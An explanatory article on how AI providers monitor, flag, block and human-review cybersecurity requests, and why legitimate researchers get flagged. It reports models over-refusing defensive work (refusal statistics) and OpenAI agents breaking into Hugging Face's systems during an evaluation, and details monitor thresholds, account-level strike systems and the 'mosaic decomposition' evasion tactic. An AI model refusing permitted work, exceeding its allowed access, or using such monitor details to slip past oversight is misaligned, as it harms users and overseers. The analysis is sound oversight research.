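# Why AI providers flag security research for human review, and what that means for confidentiality

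## What happens between a message and a human reader

Companies that offer AI models to the public run automated checks on users' messages and the models' answers for misuse such as fraud, weapons work or attacks on computers. In some cases, an employee then reads the conversation. Cybersecurity is a particular worry because the models have become good at it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated its Mythos 5 model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

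People who defend software send the models much the same material as people who attack it, so the checks flag defenders too. Defenders' conversations can also be unusually sensitive, because a description of an unfixed flaw may be enough for a reader to exploit it.

### One message

Suppose a researcher feeds malformed image files to a widely used open-source library until it crashes. The crash log shows that the program wrote outside its own memory area. The researcher pastes the log and the relevant source code into an AI assistant and asks whether the bug is exploitable.

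Many crashes pose no security risk, so the researcher asks whether this one does. If an outsider can control the stray write, the bug is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. It is unpatched because no fix exists yet. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw, and a proof of concept is a minimal exploit that shows the flaw is real. The researcher plans a coordinated disclosure, which means telling the library's maintainer privately and withholding the details from the public until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Until then, the chat contains one of the few written descriptions of the problem.

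Work like this is dual use, meaning that the same text or code serves defence and attack, so providers try to separate lower-risk tasks from higher-risk ones. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, anyone may use Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities and triage security issues, but a request to generate an exploit may go to an older model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists exploit validation among the tasks that the company's classifiers may interrupt. The question "Is this exploitable?" lies somewhere between triage and validation. For the stronger Fable 5, Anthropic counts debugging as benign and exploit development as high-risk dual use. It counts finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other tools can already find them, and high-risk if other widely available models would struggle to. The researcher cannot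 know beforehand which category the image library's flaws will fall into.

### Refusals, flags and blocks

After a researcher sends a message, seven things can happen, roughly in this order: the model answers or refuses, a monitor labels the text, the system blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model, the provider stores the text, flags build up on the account, a person reads the conversation, and the provider acts against the account. Most of these can happen without most of the others.

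A refusal is only text that the model has been trained to generate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes training it to help as fully as possible with dual-use security questions but to refuse practical guidance on such things as malware and credential theft. OpenAI says an account goes on to deeper analysis when classifiers that run separately from the model repeatedly flag it. The model can therefore answer a researcher in full while a monitor flags the exchange, or refuse a clumsily worded question that no monitor has flagged. OpenAI expects its monitors to flag some "important and valuable uses" of the model.

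A monitor is an automated system of one or more classifiers that labels prompts and responses by risk. A flag is a label the monitor gives to a message, session or account that may involve misuse. OpenAI's monitor uses a fast classifier to pick out anything about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model to sort it by risk. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model takes in, including attached files and search results, so the crash log could trigger a flag even if the researcher's own sentence would not.

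Some flags have no effect that a user would notice. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company can respond when a classifier detects a possible attempt to write malware, by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that guides the model) to steer the answer.

A block automatically stops a request or a response. A milder alternative is to send the request to another model. Requests to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for offensive techniques go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells people with routine security tasks to expect "high fallback rates". OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that in early 2026 the company similarly routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.4 in March, OpenAI stopped rerouting traffic and began to block single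 messages instead.

All of these steps can happen without a person, and none of them establishes that the user did anything wrong. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and OpenAI attaches the same caution to its safety notices. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to stop some requests that it believes are harmless, and it calls this buffer the safety margin. The improved classifier it introduced before restoring the model in July 2026 also flags benign requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

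In one arrangement, blocking replaces human review. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing, with stated exceptions. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI blocked individual messages in ZDR traffic, except for customers in its verified access programme, which loosens cyber safeguards for users who prove their identity and purpose. It limited manual review to traffic outside ZDR, where it relied on enforcement after the fact. Whether a message is blocked is therefore a poor guide to whether a person will read it. A researcher with an ordinary account could get a complete answer, see no notice, and have a reviewer open the conversation later, while a colleague with ZDR could get an error that no person at OpenAI ever looked at.

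### Storage, reading and enforcement

Data retention means that a provider stores prompts and responses after answering a request. A person can review a conversation later only if the provider has stored it, but most stored conversations need never be reviewed. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* added that by default no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations, and that access required a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that business customers still objected to the storage and that Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months.

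Repeated flags matter more than a single one. OpenAI set thresholds for the amount of high-risk cyber content from an account or user, and it looks more closely at accounts that exceed them. With GPT-5.6, if OpenAI's systems identified many of an account's recent requests as potentially risky, the company might run additional automated checks on every request from that account for a while. If the researcher asked about a tax form two weeks into work on the image library, that question could be checked too. Further risky requests extend the period of extra checks. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account, so interactions that look harmless individually can raise concern together. It uses this method for potentially harmful cyber activity, among other things.

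Human review, in which a person at the provider or its contractor reads the text of a conversation, comes late in the sequence and only under certain conditions. For accounts that pass its thresholds, OpenAI described further automated analysis and, "for certain cases", a manual review. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Azure cloud, uses AI models for review by default and adds human reviewers "as necessary". Those employees can read text that the monitoring system has flagged or that forms part of a potentially abusive pattern of use, so they can see a researcher's messages that were not themselves flagged. The companies do not state in these documents what share of flags lead to human review.

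Human review does not always lead to action against the account. Microsoft allows its reviewers to correct a classification as well as confirm it, and a reviewer who reads the crash log may decide that the monitor was wrong and close the case. Even then, one more person has seen the details of an unpatched vulnerability.

Enforcement can also happen without a human reader. Azure customers whom Microsoft has approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from human review and from having their data stored for it. Automated review may continue. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review to lower the risk of further restrictions.

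Anthropic reserves the right to warn a user, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. If suspicious traffic to its specialised cyber models passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access through the API, the interface other software uses to call a model. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a company labels its traffic by end user, OpenAI can cut off one person, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access because of one researcher's project.

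Contesting a mistaken flag can also compromise confidentiality, because a researcher who explains the bug in full to prove good faith discloses it to the provider's support staff. OpenAI asks people whose legitimate requests keep failing to send support the request ID and a brief, redacted description of the task, without proprietary data.

### How to count a monitor's mistakes

Three measures describe how well a monitor works, and they are easy to confuse. In an invented example, 10,000 conversations pass through a monitor, and 100 of them involve real misuse.

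| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the monitor catches, which is 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, which is 90 of 387, or about 23%. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the monitor flags, which is 297 of 9,900, or 3%.

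Precision is the share of flagged conversations that involve misuse. In this example, more than three quarters of the flagged conversations are innocent. The false positive rate matters more to an innocent user, because it is the chance that an innocent conversation gets flagged. If only 10 of the 10,000 conversations involved misuse and the monitor worked exactly as before, precision would fall to about 3%, but the innocent user's risk of being flagged would not change.

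In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported that its reasoning monitor had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1% on user prompts, and 88.8% and 24.1% on the model's responses. OpenAI deliberately filled the test with hard examples, including borderline ones, so these figures do not describe everyday traffic, and it gave no false positive rate with them. It wrote that it had favoured recall at the expense of precision, and that false positives increase the volume of human review. Reviewers therefore see some innocent text, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

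The figures can also mislead because legitimate research can count as a true positive. OpenAI's monitor is meant to find both harmful actions and high-risk dual-use content, which includes complex exploitation techniques and vulnerability research by autonomous agents. If a researcher asks for an elaborate proof of concept, a flag may be correct by the monitor's standards even though the researcher has done nothing wrong. A more accurate monitor of this design would still flag the researcher.

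### Two innocent users

Suppose one person does security research and another chats about ordinary matters, and neither intends harm. Whose text is a person at the provider more likely to read, and why?

The chance that a flag leads a person to read a given conversation is the probability that the monitor flags it multiplied by the probability that a person reads it once it is flagged. The first probability depends on the subject and on where the provider sets its classifiers' thresholds. The second depends on whether the provider stores the text, how serious the flag is, and what else the account has done. Security work could raise either probability, and a comparison of flag rates alone doesn't show how often people read the flagged conversations.

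The gap between security researchers and other users widens over many conversations. If a monitor flags 3% of innocent security conversations and 0.1% of innocent ordinary ones (these numbers are again invented), and flags are independent, a researcher who has 50 conversations in a month has a 78% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>). Another user with the same number of conversations has about a 5% chance. Real flags probably cluster, since someone who works on one bug for a week sends similar text every day. Clustering would lower the researcher's chance of being flagged at all, but would make a researcher who is flagged more likely to reach an account threshold.

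"Ordinary matters" here means topics such as recipes, travel, office letters and homework. It excludes self-harm, biology and child safety, which providers handle separately. OpenAI runs additional checks on biological requests, much like those on cyber requests, and Anthropic has separate classifiers for biology. Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to self-harm. For child safety, Anthropic compares images uploaded to its own products with databases of known child abuse material and reports any such material it detects to the authorities.

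## Why legitimate security work resembles attack preparation

A criminal who wanted to break into computers through the image library could send an AI assistant the same crash log and question as the researcher. A correct answer would help either of them. A monitor that read both conversations might find no difference between them, because the difference is in what each person plans to do with the answer.

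### What the conversation leaves out

Whether security work is legitimate depends mostly on who owns the target, whether the owner has agreed to the work, and what the person intends to do with the results. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". It permits security research on systems the user owns or operates, research the owner has authorised, and research within the rules of a bug bounty, a programme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. A prompt rarely contains proof of ownership, authorisation or intent.

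Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) note in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities could be routine defensive testing or the first step of a breach. They conclude that nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request alone, and they propose judging its technical content instead. Their framework rates how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the task takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Scanning the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, scanning it for vulnerabilities contributes a little, writing exploits for them contributes a lot, and finding live targets and running the exploits against them carries out the attack.

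Linder and colleagues suggest that a request is more likely to be malicious if legitimate users rarely make it. This works against specialists such as the researcher, whose honest work looks suspicious partly because very few people ever need an exploit for an image parser.

An exploit that works on a researcher's own laptop may work on every computer with the same version of the library, so owning the test machine doesn't rule out harm elsewhere. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a proof of concept helps someone build a full attack. It graded proofs of concept from level 1, which only shows that the bug is reachable, to level 4, which achieves the unauthorised result or nearly does. It then tested how often two AI models could build working exploits with and without a proof of concept to start from. With a level 4 proof of concept, one model's successes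 rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and the other's from 21 to 26. At level 3, which gives an attacker a strong, reusable capability, successes rose from 14 to 17 and from 11 to 18 out of 24. A monitor that rates such text as useful to attackers is therefore correct even when a legitimate researcher wrote it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic sort requests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides cyber activity into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Low-risk dual use is legitimate or educational work that could plausibly support an unauthorised operation. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation techniques, "agentic vulnerability research", large-scale scanning, and the use of offensive security tools against hardened systems, provided the work doesn't steal data, deploy malware or do other damage. Harmful actions are unauthorised or destructive acts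 against other people's systems, such as credential theft. OpenAI uses these categories to decide which accounts to refer for human review.

In agentic vulnerability research, an AI agent looks for flaws over many steps with little human direction. Both a researcher and a criminal could do this by leaving an agent to work on the image library overnight. OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6 are more specific. They allow debugging and "human-led" searches for vulnerabilities in code. For users outside its verified access programme, OpenAI restricts large-scale agentic research and the development of chained exploits, which combine several flaws. OpenAI reasons that serious attackers need dozens or hundreds of turns with a model, so it worries more about long autonomous work than about single answers. Defenders with a large codebase to search also need many turns, so they have the same reason to use an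 agent.

Anthropic sorts requests more by type of task. In mid-2026, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* named two categories that the company blocked by default. Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, is almost always malicious. High-risk dual use, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it or building offensive tools, has legitimate defensive applications. For Fable 5, Anthropic added low-risk dual use and benign use. It concedes that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including ways of evading security software, but judges that attackers gain far more from them. It describes high-risk dual use as part of security professionals' daily work and intends to block it on Fable 5 until the company can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

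Anthropic and OpenAI both used the term "high-risk dual use" but treated the category differently. Anthropic blocked it by default. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave logged-in users access to high-risk capabilities by default, monitored them, and required frequent users of those capabilities to verify their identity. The same exploit work might therefore have been visibly blocked by Anthropic but silently flagged by OpenAI.

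### Monitor error and policy scope

Some innocent people are flagged because the monitor misclassifies their request, for example by treating a question about a tax form as an attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model may misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic has accepted some errors in advance by using a safety margin that deliberately catches some harmless requests. A more accurate monitor would make fewer mistakes and need a smaller margin.

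Other flags result from the scope of the policy. If a policy covers elaborate proofs of concept, a monitor that applies it correctly will flag one even when the researcher is innocent. Only a narrower policy or evidence about the researcher could prevent such a flag, however accurate the monitor is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under its default settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved defenders. For cyber red-teaming, which means imitating attackers to test defences, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. These figures measure completed tasks, not flags, but they show that the default settings stop work that OpenAI itself considers useful to defenders.

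Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected roughly 85% fewer classifier interventions than on Fable 5. The forecast did not cover human review, but a single category of mostly ordinary work seems to have accounted for a large share of the interventions.

When experts disagree about how to categorize a request, it is hard to tell whether a monitor flagged it in error or because it falls within the monitor's scope. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts grade each proof of concept. Pairs of experts gave the same grade 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether the request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. In the remaining 17.6% of comparisons, a monitor that agreed with one expert would have been wrong according to the other.

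When security work is flagged because the policy covers it, the flag can also lead to wider restrictions on that person. OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts it assesses as higher risk, and that setting refuses most of the dual-use work Astra normally allows. If a researcher's legitimate exploit work raises the account's risk rating, the model could then refuse simpler tasks as well.

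### Five cases

The table applies both schemes to five common tasks. OpenAI publishes definitions but few examples, so its column is an inference from them.

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic, for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a published flaw | Low-risk dual use | Benign |
| Reverse engineering malware | Dual use; harmful if the result is working malware for use on others | Benign; prohibited if the user wants to modify or debug the malware |
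| Validating a crash in one's own code | Low-risk dual use if a person leads; high-risk if an agent does extended research | Benign as debugging; high-risk dual use if it requires an exploit |
| Writing a proof of concept for a bug bounty | High-risk dual use if the technique is complex | High-risk dual use |
| Testing a client's network | High-risk dual use; harmful if unauthorised | High-risk dual use |

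When a request concerns a published flaw, it helps to confirm that the flaw really is public and has a fix. A provider could check this in a public vulnerability database without knowing anything about the user. If the user only wants an explanation, the monitor probably flagged the request by mistake. A request for a working exploit is riskier because many system owners will not have installed the fix. Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation partly because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports or from the fix itself.

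An analyst who takes ransomware apart to write a detection rule asks much the same questions as a criminal who wants to copy it. Knowing where the sample came from and where the results will go would help distinguish them. An incident record could show that the analyst's employer found the file on its own network, and the finished detection rule would be partial evidence of where the results are going. Even work that a provider classes as benign may be interrupted. Anthropic lists reverse engineering of malware as benign for Fable 5, but in October 2026 it warned users of its generally available models that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

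To confirm that a user is investigating a crash in their own code, a provider would need proof that they maintain it, such as control of the project's repository. As a rough substitute, Opus 5's rules allow vulnerability discovery in source code and block it in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Developers generally have the source of their own programs, while outsiders often have only the compiled version. But anyone can download the source of open-source software such as the image library, so the rules would allow both the researcher and an attacker to look for vulnerabilities in code they don't own.

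Anthropic's Usage Policy permits research within an authorised programme, but the company lists bug bounties among the high-risk activities it aims to block on Fable 5. A researcher can therefore follow the policy and still be blocked as intended. A bounty programme's published rules would show whether the target and method are allowed, but an attacker can quote those rules too, so the provider would also need evidence that the user is taking part and will report the flaw.

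A signed authorisation distinguishes a legitimate test of a client's network from an attack. It names the systems and the dates, and comes from someone with authority over those systems. Authorisation matters a great deal under OpenAI's scheme because the client's network is a third party's system, and OpenAI defines harmful actions partly by whether they are unauthorised. The same commands could be classed as high-risk dual use on Friday and as a harmful action on Monday if the contract has expired by then. Anthropic asks companies' own testing teams that apply for looser safeguards to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

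### How often models refuse defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models lack this outside evidence. They collected 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers knew where the requests came from, so they could treat every one as legitimate, but the models could not verify the source. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

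The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. When a request contained attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate was 30.5%, compared with 11.2% for other requests. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a system to resist attack), 34.3% about malware analysis and 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, but none about log analysis.

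Vocabulary only partly explained the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained one classifier to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning, and another to predict them from the presence of attack terms and claims of authorisation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.827 and the second 0.572. The models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, as requests for help with defensive work often are.

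Requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other requests. Among requests with attack vocabulary, the refusal rate was 50.0% with such a mention and 28.7% without. This second comparison is uncertain because the paper's percentages imply that only about ten conversations included both attack vocabulary and such a mention.

These rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with a program that searched the models' answers for set phrases. In a sample of 200 answers that people also checked by hand, the program labelled 50% as refusals, while the reviewers' majority vote labelled 35%. The phrases it searched for included "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could contain. The overcount may be largest for the tasks with the highest reported refusal rates.

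The study is also only indirect evidence about flags and human review, because it measured refusals by models that are now two years old. Its results make it plausible that automated systems confuse defence with attack, but it did not measure how often monitors do so today.

Newer models still refuse many safe requests. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models in 2026 on 430 tasks, each split into analysing a vulnerability, writing a proof of concept and writing an exploit. They counted analysis and low-level proofs of concept as safe, and the rest as risky. Of the seven models whose developers keep the weights private, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. These figures also measure refusals, but the tasks are much harder than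 ordinary security questions, so comparing the percentages with the 12.2% from the student competition does not show a trend.

Refusals can matter in an emergency. Saebo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Hugging Face responded to the attack, leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, and the company switched to open-weight models, which it could run itself.

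### Why providers cannot simply believe defenders

Models and monitors cannot simply accept a user's statement that the work is authorised, because attackers can make the same statement just as easily. Campbell and colleagues note that attackers often pose as security researchers, and suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. Linder and colleagues also consider stated purpose an unreliable basis for a decision.

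A claim of authorisation can be evidence of misuse even when most people who make it are honest, if attackers are more likely than defenders to make it. Judging from the competition data, only about 6% of the defenders' conversations contained such a claim. If 30% of attackers' conversations did (an invented figure), a claim would multiply the odds of misuse by five. With one attacker for every 99 defenders, the chance of misuse would rise from 1% to about 5%. About 95% of the people making the claim would be telling the truth, but a monitor would still have reason to look at them more closely. Campbell and colleagues had no attackers' conversations for comparison, so their study can't show whether the models' suspicion was justified.

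They nevertheless call it a failure that models do not consider authorisation, since real security teams have explicit, auditable permission. They also argue that defenders bear more of the burden, because attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders' employers often require the safer ones. The newer results support part of this. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested rarely refused anything and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. If many attackers move to such models, a larger share of the people flagged on monitored services will be innocent.

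The resemblance between legitimate security work and attack preparation strengthens the case for evidence that an attacker can't simply type into a prompt, such as an identity check or confirmation from the system's owner. It doesn't make an unsupported claim of legitimate work more believable. OpenAI cites the risk of flagging valuable defensive work as its reason for expanding verified access, but it still monitors verified users.

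## How cyber monitors decide what to flag

OpenAI introduced the best-documented cyber monitor in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. It took the basic design from its existing controls for biology.

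The monitor scans users' prompts, the model's answers and its tool calls, which are the commands an AI agent sends to other software. A researcher who leaves an agent working on the image library overnight can therefore be flagged for the agent's answers or tool calls.

### Sorting by topic

A fast classifier first separates text about cybersecurity from everything else, without assessing risk. A question about choosing a password manager and a request for ransomware both concern security, so both should go on to a slower reasoning model, which assigns a risk category. People who write about security get this closer review because of the subject alone, although the review is still automated at this stage.

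A classifier of this kind usually gives each text a score, and its developer chooses a threshold above which a text counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more security text, but also more text about other things. OpenAI chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the cybersecurity content in a sample resembling its real traffic. The sample had synthetic labels, which normally means that a model assigned them. If so, the 90% figure measures agreement with a model's labels rather than with human experts.

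Up to a tenth of security text may therefore never reach the reasoning model. OpenAI published no precision figure for the topic classifier, so outsiders cannot tell how much unrelated text it passes on. That text probably includes ordinary programming, since a crash log from a video game looks much like one from a security audit. Such mistakes use some of OpenAI's computing time but rarely affect the user, because the reasoning model can still label the text harmless.

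### Assigning a risk category

OpenAI describes the reasoning model as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it released for other developers to download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with older safety classifiers, which infer the boundary between safe and unsafe content from thousands of examples of each, without receiving the written policy. A gpt-oss-safeguard model receives the policy together with the text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a label along with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends this approach for nuanced subjects and for cases where good labels matter more than speed, which is probably why the fast classifier runs first.

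If the AI assistant tells the researcher why the image library crashed, the reasoning model would compare the answer with OpenAI's definitions and probably label it low-risk dual use, which the monitor does not count as a positive. If the answer also showed how the stray write could give an outsider control of the program, the label might change to high-risk dual use, which does count. The same question can therefore get different labels, depending on how far the assistant goes in answering it.

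The policy is separate from the model, so a developer can change what such a monitor flags by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI had already revised its definitions of high-risk dual use and harmful actions by the time it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and it warned that the definitions might change again. Research that has passed for months may therefore be flagged later, even if the work itself hasn't changed.

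The label's written reasoning also affects confidentiality. It could help a reviewer quickly close a case that was flagged by mistake. But an explanation of why an exploit is dangerous may contain the gist of the exploit, and a provider that stores the explanation then has a second description of the vulnerability.

### What the published tests measured

In OpenAI's February test, the reasoning model had a recall of 77.8% on prompts and 88.8% on answers, so it missed about 22 of every 100 risky prompts and 11 of every 100 risky answers. Its precision was 37.1% on prompts and 24.1% on answers. This means it flagged 1.7 prompts that were not risky by OpenAI's standards for each risky prompt it caught, and 3.1 such answers for each risky answer.

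The deliberately hard examples included misuse that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled every example by hand and calibrated their labels with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that experts can still disagree about edge cases, so some of the monitor's apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

The company also left out the share of test examples that were truly risky. But if it calculated recall and precision on the same examples, that share would determine the missing false positive rate. With *p* as the share of risky examples:

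false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × *p* / (1 − *p*)

| If this share of the test was risky | False positive rate on prompts | False positive rate on answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 33.0% | 69.9% |

A false positive rate cannot exceed 100%, so at most 43% of the prompts and 26% of the answers were risky. Unless risky examples were rare in the test, the monitor wrongly flagged a large share of the non-risky ones. Many of those were borderline security work, like that of the researcher with the image library, so the test is a better guide to that researcher's experience than to that of someone who asks how to set up a firewall.

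The test result is a poor guide to precision in everyday use because real traffic differs from the test. Most security text is easier to classify than the test examples, which should raise precision, but real misuse is also likely to be rarer, which lowers it. Suppose that 1% of the prompts reaching the reasoning model are risky and that it catches 77.8% of them. Precision would be 44% if the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining prompts, but only 14% if it wrongly flagged 5%. The published results aren't enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

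The recall figures also describe only part of the system. The topic classifier has to flag a risky message before the reasoning model can label it. If the topic classifier caught 90% of risky prompts and the reasoning model caught 77.8% of those, together they would catch about 70%. The real figure may be higher, since the most dangerous requests are often the easiest to recognise as security-related.

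### Why OpenAI accepts so many false flags

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use by accident because it favours recall over precision. The case for this choice is that missing an attack does more harm than a false alarm. If it does 100 times as much harm (an invented ratio), it is worth flagging anything with more than about a 1% chance of being an attack, even though most flags could then be false. Anthropic's safety margin reflects the same preference.

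There is some evidence that the safeguards prevent serious harm. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. This evidence covers one incident, and OpenAI ran the test itself.

The harm from a false alarm also varies too much for a single ratio to capture. A mistaken block on a tax question wastes a minute, but a mistaken flag could do far more harm if it leads a stranger to read about an unfixed flaw in a widely used library. That harm would fall on the researcher and the library's users, not the provider.

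OpenAI listed the monitor's limited precision among the risks that remained after its safeguards. It explained that reviewing many false positives creates a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem, which can delay the detection of malicious actors. At the precision in the test, a reviewer opening flagged answers at random would have to read about four to find one that the monitor had labelled correctly, and that one might still come from a legitimate researcher. OpenAI runs further automated analysis before it involves people, which should improve the odds, but it has not published by how much.

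A provider could reduce reviewers' work by raising the threshold for flagging, but it would miss more attacks. It could also narrow its policy or judge users on more than one message.

### How flags add up on an account

OpenAI judges users partly on their behaviour over time because the attacks it worries about most are sustained operations. An attacker can also split a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk, and a monitor that labels one message at a time may miss the campaign. OpenAI called this tactic "mosaic decomposition" and described it as under-studied.

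From the start, it therefore tracked each account's total risk, with a system of strikes that could lead to review by experts. Its description of how an account reaches a human reviewer has changed with successive models:

| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | GPT-5.6, July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to deeper analysis | A flagged session | An account reaching certain thresholds of flags | An account reaching defined risk thresholds |
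| When a person may review | "Certain high risk cases" | "Certain cases", outside ZDR | "Certain cases" |
| What OpenAI assesses | Potential for real-world harm, and apparent intent | Potential for misuse, and apparent intent | Potential for misuse |

Read literally, the February wording means that a single flagged session could trigger deeper analysis. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI tied that analysis to an accumulation of flags, which is better for someone who sets off the monitor once by accident. In February, human review was for "high risk" cases, but OpenAI dropped that phrase in March. Reviewers may now read more kinds of conversation, or the drafting may only be looser, since OpenAI also said in the March document that its new thresholds measured high-risk cyber content.

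OpenAI also broadened its description of the conduct it may punish. In February it reserved the right to act against high-risk dual-use activity if it saw signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation towards harm. In March it dropped "high-risk" and referred only to "dual use activity", with the same two conditions. OpenAI does not disclose in these documents how many flags make up a threshold or how long a flag counts. It says its thresholds differ between products and will keep changing. SC Media reports that the company weighs severity, repeat behaviour and legal obligations in enforcement decisions.

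A threshold filters out random errors well but is much less effective against systematic ones. If the monitor wrongly flags a question about a tax form, the same user's next question will probably pass, and the account will stay below the threshold. But a monitor that mistakes one message about the image library for an attack will tend to make the same mistake with the next twenty, because they contain the same code and terms. The account then looks like a persistent attacker's, although every flag comes from the same error.

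The "pattern of escalation" causes a similar problem for researchers. A researcher investigating a crash first finds its cause, then checks whether an outsider can control the stray write, and then writes a proof of concept. Each step is closer to an attack than the last, and an attacker would take the same steps in the same order. The researcher's next step is to email the maintainer privately, but the monitor usually can't scan that email.

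OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists repeated attempts at exploit chaining or at large-scale vulnerability research as examples of behaviour that can lead to enforcement. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, restrict the most advanced capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The company no longer lists the user's apparent intent among the things its signals assess, but it can still act on signs of malicious intent. It concedes that account-level enforcement is a "coarse-grained tool" for dual-use work.

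### More classifiers in GPT-5.6

With GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI kept the two-stage design and added activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activations (the numerical patterns inside it as it generates an answer) rather than the text. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. The answer then resumes or stops for good. OpenAI uses this system for higher-risk cases and sends worrying conversations on to the reasoning model.

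OpenAI also changed how it sorts text by topic for Sol and Terra. It now runs activation-based topic classifiers alongside updated versions of the older ones, and sends text to the reasoning model if any of them flags it. Under this rule, adding a classifier can only increase the amount of text the reasoning model reviews. The new classifiers should catch some security content that the older ones miss, but they will also flag some text by mistake.

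OpenAI published new test results for the system as a whole. Recall for cybersecurity was 80.6% overall, 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on answers. Overall recall for biology was 94.8%. The test again used difficult material: borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour the company had not seen in practice. The February results covered only the reasoning model and used different examples, so the small differences between the two sets of figures are not evidence of improvement or decline.

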